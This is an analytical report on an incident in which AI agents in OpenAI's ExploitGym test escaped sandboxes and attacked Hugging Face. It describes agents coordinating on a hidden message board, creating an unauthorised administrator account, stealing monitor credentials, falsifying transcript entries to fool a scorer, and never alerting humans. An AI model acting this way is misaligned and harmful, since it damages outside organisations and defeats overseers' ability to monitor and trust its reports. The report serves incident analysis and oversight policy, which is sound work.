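| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that about 1,200 of them used a new message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI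 never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data.

OpenAI found the connection by comparing records. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also seen OpenAI's server name and the same outside account in its own investigation.

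### Why the outage got a response

OpenAI's employees had at least two chances to open an incident before the outage. In late May an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and noticed that its agents were passing messages through Artifactory. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board, which both groups had seen.

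The June 27 advice may have seemed reasonable at the time. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to behave like hackers, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons or say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

To restore Artifactory after the outage, responders had to look inside it, and they found an administrator account that no employee had created. Agents had set it up on June 26 and had been using its administrator access for more than a week. If they had sent somewhat fewer requests, Artifactory might have stayed up and perhaps nobody would have looked. The agents' conduct was a subtle failure until July 4. Even after that, a severity scale based on customers' use of a product would have rated it low, since OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on the availability of its products.

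OpenAI then concentrated on Artifactory. It removed the shared login, blocked the routes the agents had used, and told the software's maker about the flaw. It had a new copy running about five and a half hours after it opened the incident. The rebuild erased the message board from the live service, but it did not change the weights of the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by 16:01 that day they were leaving each other messages again.

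OpenAI did act without an outage on July 19, when its monitoring tool reported unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Staff may have been more watchful because of the incident two weeks earlier, or this alert may have looked more serious than the one in June. The published record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

A short incident record in May would have taken very little work. If the internal team and the June responders had each written one under a heading such as "agents exchanging messages through Artifactory", the people investigating the outage could have found both with one search. They would then have had a reason to keep the tests off until someone could explain the messages.

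### Containment

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's computer clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
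|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Blocked new runs, cut the agents' network access, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages |
| July 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and locked away the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
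| July 29 | Shut down another version from the same family, which it had found running after July 23 |

The last entry suggests OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its models were running. Without such a list, an operator can't be sure it has stopped a model everywhere.

OpenAI also rebuilt the cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding can destroy evidence, but the company had saved Artifactory's old storage on July 5 and copied the files from the outside account before removing them. Those files linked the incident to Hugging Face.

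Locking away the weights made the investigation harder. Wijk and colleagues arrived on the evening of July 29, four days after OpenAI had stopped all use of the main model, so they could not prompt it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not replay a run with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with its models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this model would attack in most runs or whether the attack depended on a few early messages.

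OpenAI had good reason to put containment first, because the model's agents had escaped their sandboxes, been cut off and escaped again. But the company kept the weights, so the experiments remain possible. An investigator could run the model on a machine with no network connection and supply it with the recorded tool responses. In its July proposal for such inquiries, METR had asked for access to the models involved.

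### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk and colleagues planned one two-day visit but made three visits totaling six days, and their evidence changed greatly between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of agents' relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 at first, about 280 by the end | Not yet measured |
| August 5 and 6 | About 285 | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
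| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of message-board activity |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board, which left much less room for selection. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

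To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only the likely author for six, and neither for one. The agents in the collection had therefore written nearly all the messages, but some of their transcripts ended too early, and others had lost a stretch when an agent's sandbox reset.

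If the agent finds 93 of 100 sampled actions, the true share could easily lie between 86% and 97%. A separate method suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with that range. Both methods measure only activity connected with the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board would have appeared in neither the search nor the sample. The investigators found some communication elsewhere and judged it to be a small minority.

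The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them in about 139,000 cases. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it uses places where known times are close together. The estimates are good enough to date the stages of the attack, but where known times are sparse, they can't reliably show which of two agents acted first.

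At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contain entries that agents falsified. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had found their answers. The scorer actually checked only the answers. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a careful forgery would have been harder to spot. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them. The transcripts did show how agents set up the falsification, so a careful reader could find it. A second record kept out of the agents' reach would also have shown which commands really ran.

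Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators found no case where they succeeded. The falsified entries still give another reason to be cautious about METR's earlier finding that no agent in its catalogue had effectively erased evidence from its logs.

### The limits of AI analysis

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

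Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes they did not notice for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and although they did not catch it lying, they can't rule out that it misled them.

An early AI search for deception missed the falsified entries. The investigators came across them in follow-up work on their third visit, and then ran a search designed for transcript tampering. They ran twelve AI searches in all, but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them, including one on sophisticated attempts to evade security checks. A finding that agents did not do something is therefore much weaker than a finding that they did, which is fairly strong when backed by a quotation that a person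 has read in context.

A second model from another company might have caught some of the first model's errors. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts, which it would have been unlikely to allow during a crisis.

### Where the two reports differ

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 20 to July 29 | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Subject | The intrusion, training, response and repairs | The agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration |
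| Causes | Habits of cheating that training had rewarded, impossible tasks, great persistence, messages from other agents | Impossible tasks, a shared Artifactory, very long runs, a mistaken belief about the scorer; training was out of scope |
| Missed signals | May observation, June 27 advice, incomplete understanding on July 5 | Out of scope |
| Admitted gaps | Review of its response process unfinished | Missing activity, falsified entries, unreliable AI analysis, no access to the main model |

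The reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had already worked out their answers and believed that those alone would not pass. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but adds that beliefs about the scorer led many agents to keep attacking after they had their answers. The motive affects which fixes would work. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but giving agents a way to report that a task was impossible might have.

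Both reports blame impossible tasks but give different figures for how common they were. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The figures are compatible because OpenAI's scorer did not check how tasks were solved, so models may have "solved" some impossible ones by cheating.

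The statements about tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or OpenAI may not have observed every case. The investigators could not ask about it because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

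Only OpenAI's report covers the missed signals, so no outsider has checked that part. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It doesn't explain why the May observation went no further, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such cases.

### Criticism of the terms

Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were asking for more information about the incident and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and to release the details so that others in the industry could study them.

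According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Senator Josh Hawley complained in a September 9 letter, after the reports came out, that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model and that the investigators could not query it. He also accused the company of letting the tests continue even though it knew that agents were misbehaving. The published record partly supports this accusation. It shows that some employees knew about the messages before the tests resumed on July 7, but not that the people who approved the restart knew.

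On August 3, Wijk and colleagues asked OpenAI for a broader collection of data. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling it would take too long, but supplied most of what they wanted less than two weeks later. It twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data each time, which improved the report a great deal. Before the third visit, they had found no falsified entries. They had also seen "PHASEONE" repeatedly in the messages but thought it was a stage of some project, when it was the name of an agent that directed hundreds of others.

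The extra visits did not widen the investigation's scope. The agreed period began on June 26 and included the June 27 alert, but the agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. The investigators could describe what the agents did that day but not examine why the staff let them continue. OpenAI also left out three topics that METR had proposed for such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI addresses the last topic in its own report, using evidence the investigators did not check.

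Time pressure explains some of this, since the investigators started nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A short first inquiry was useful, and a second could now cover the response.

### The new escalation rules

OpenAI plans to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. OpenAI describes these main parts:

- AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem
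- the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can stop the run
- if the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity
- a list of triggers, such as unauthorised messages between agents, determines who must respond and how
- named roles decide when to pause work, isolate systems, tell affected organisations and restart

The rule about pausing is the most important change. On June 27 the tests continued because staff saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, staff would have had to stop the tests unless somebody could show that the alert was false. The messages between agents would have been enough on their own to trigger a pause.

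False alarms will lose OpenAI working time under the rule. If monitors page the staff ten times a month, nine of the alerts are false, and each false alert pauses a run for three hours, OpenAI loses 27 hours of work a month. That is a small loss compared with the disruption in July, when it shut down a whole family of models and delayed its most advanced training runs. The lost time would rise quickly if the monitors were much less accurate, and staff might then start to dismiss alerts too easily.

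OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors with this incident in mind, and it gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, since staff had received one two weeks before the attack and let the test run.

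Several of these measures were unfinished in August. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists triggers it was still developing and roles it had yet to define, without dates or owners. The plan also gives agents no way to raise an alarm. In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct. None did, and some noted that they had no obvious way to do so. A reporting channel would take little work to build, although the transcripts suggest that few agents would have used it.

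### Since the reports

More of the agents' activity has come to light since August 26. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* carries a Reuters account of OpenAI agents using a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company about such reports in a separate letter. OpenAI's technical report also omits the agents' access to Australia's Medicare portal on June 18, which fell outside the dates the investigators covered. Both August reports therefore only partly describe what OpenAI's agents did that summer, even if they cover the Hugging Face attack well.

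Hawley held a Senate hearing on the incident on September 30. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified, and OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter argued that policymakers need reliable facts about AI systems' observed behavior (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He told the senators that agents now work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies rely on AI to monitor AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work.

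Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. A day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Liability would give developers a stronger reason to prevent such attacks, but it could also discourage the reporting that Painter asked for. OpenAI's admission about June 27, for example, is among the most useful facts in its report, but a plaintiff could also use it against the company. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to report the basic facts of an incident whether or not anyone sues.

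METR's inquiry at Anthropic has wider terms than the one at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in question and talk to employees, so its investigators can look for earlier signals that Anthropic's staff missed.
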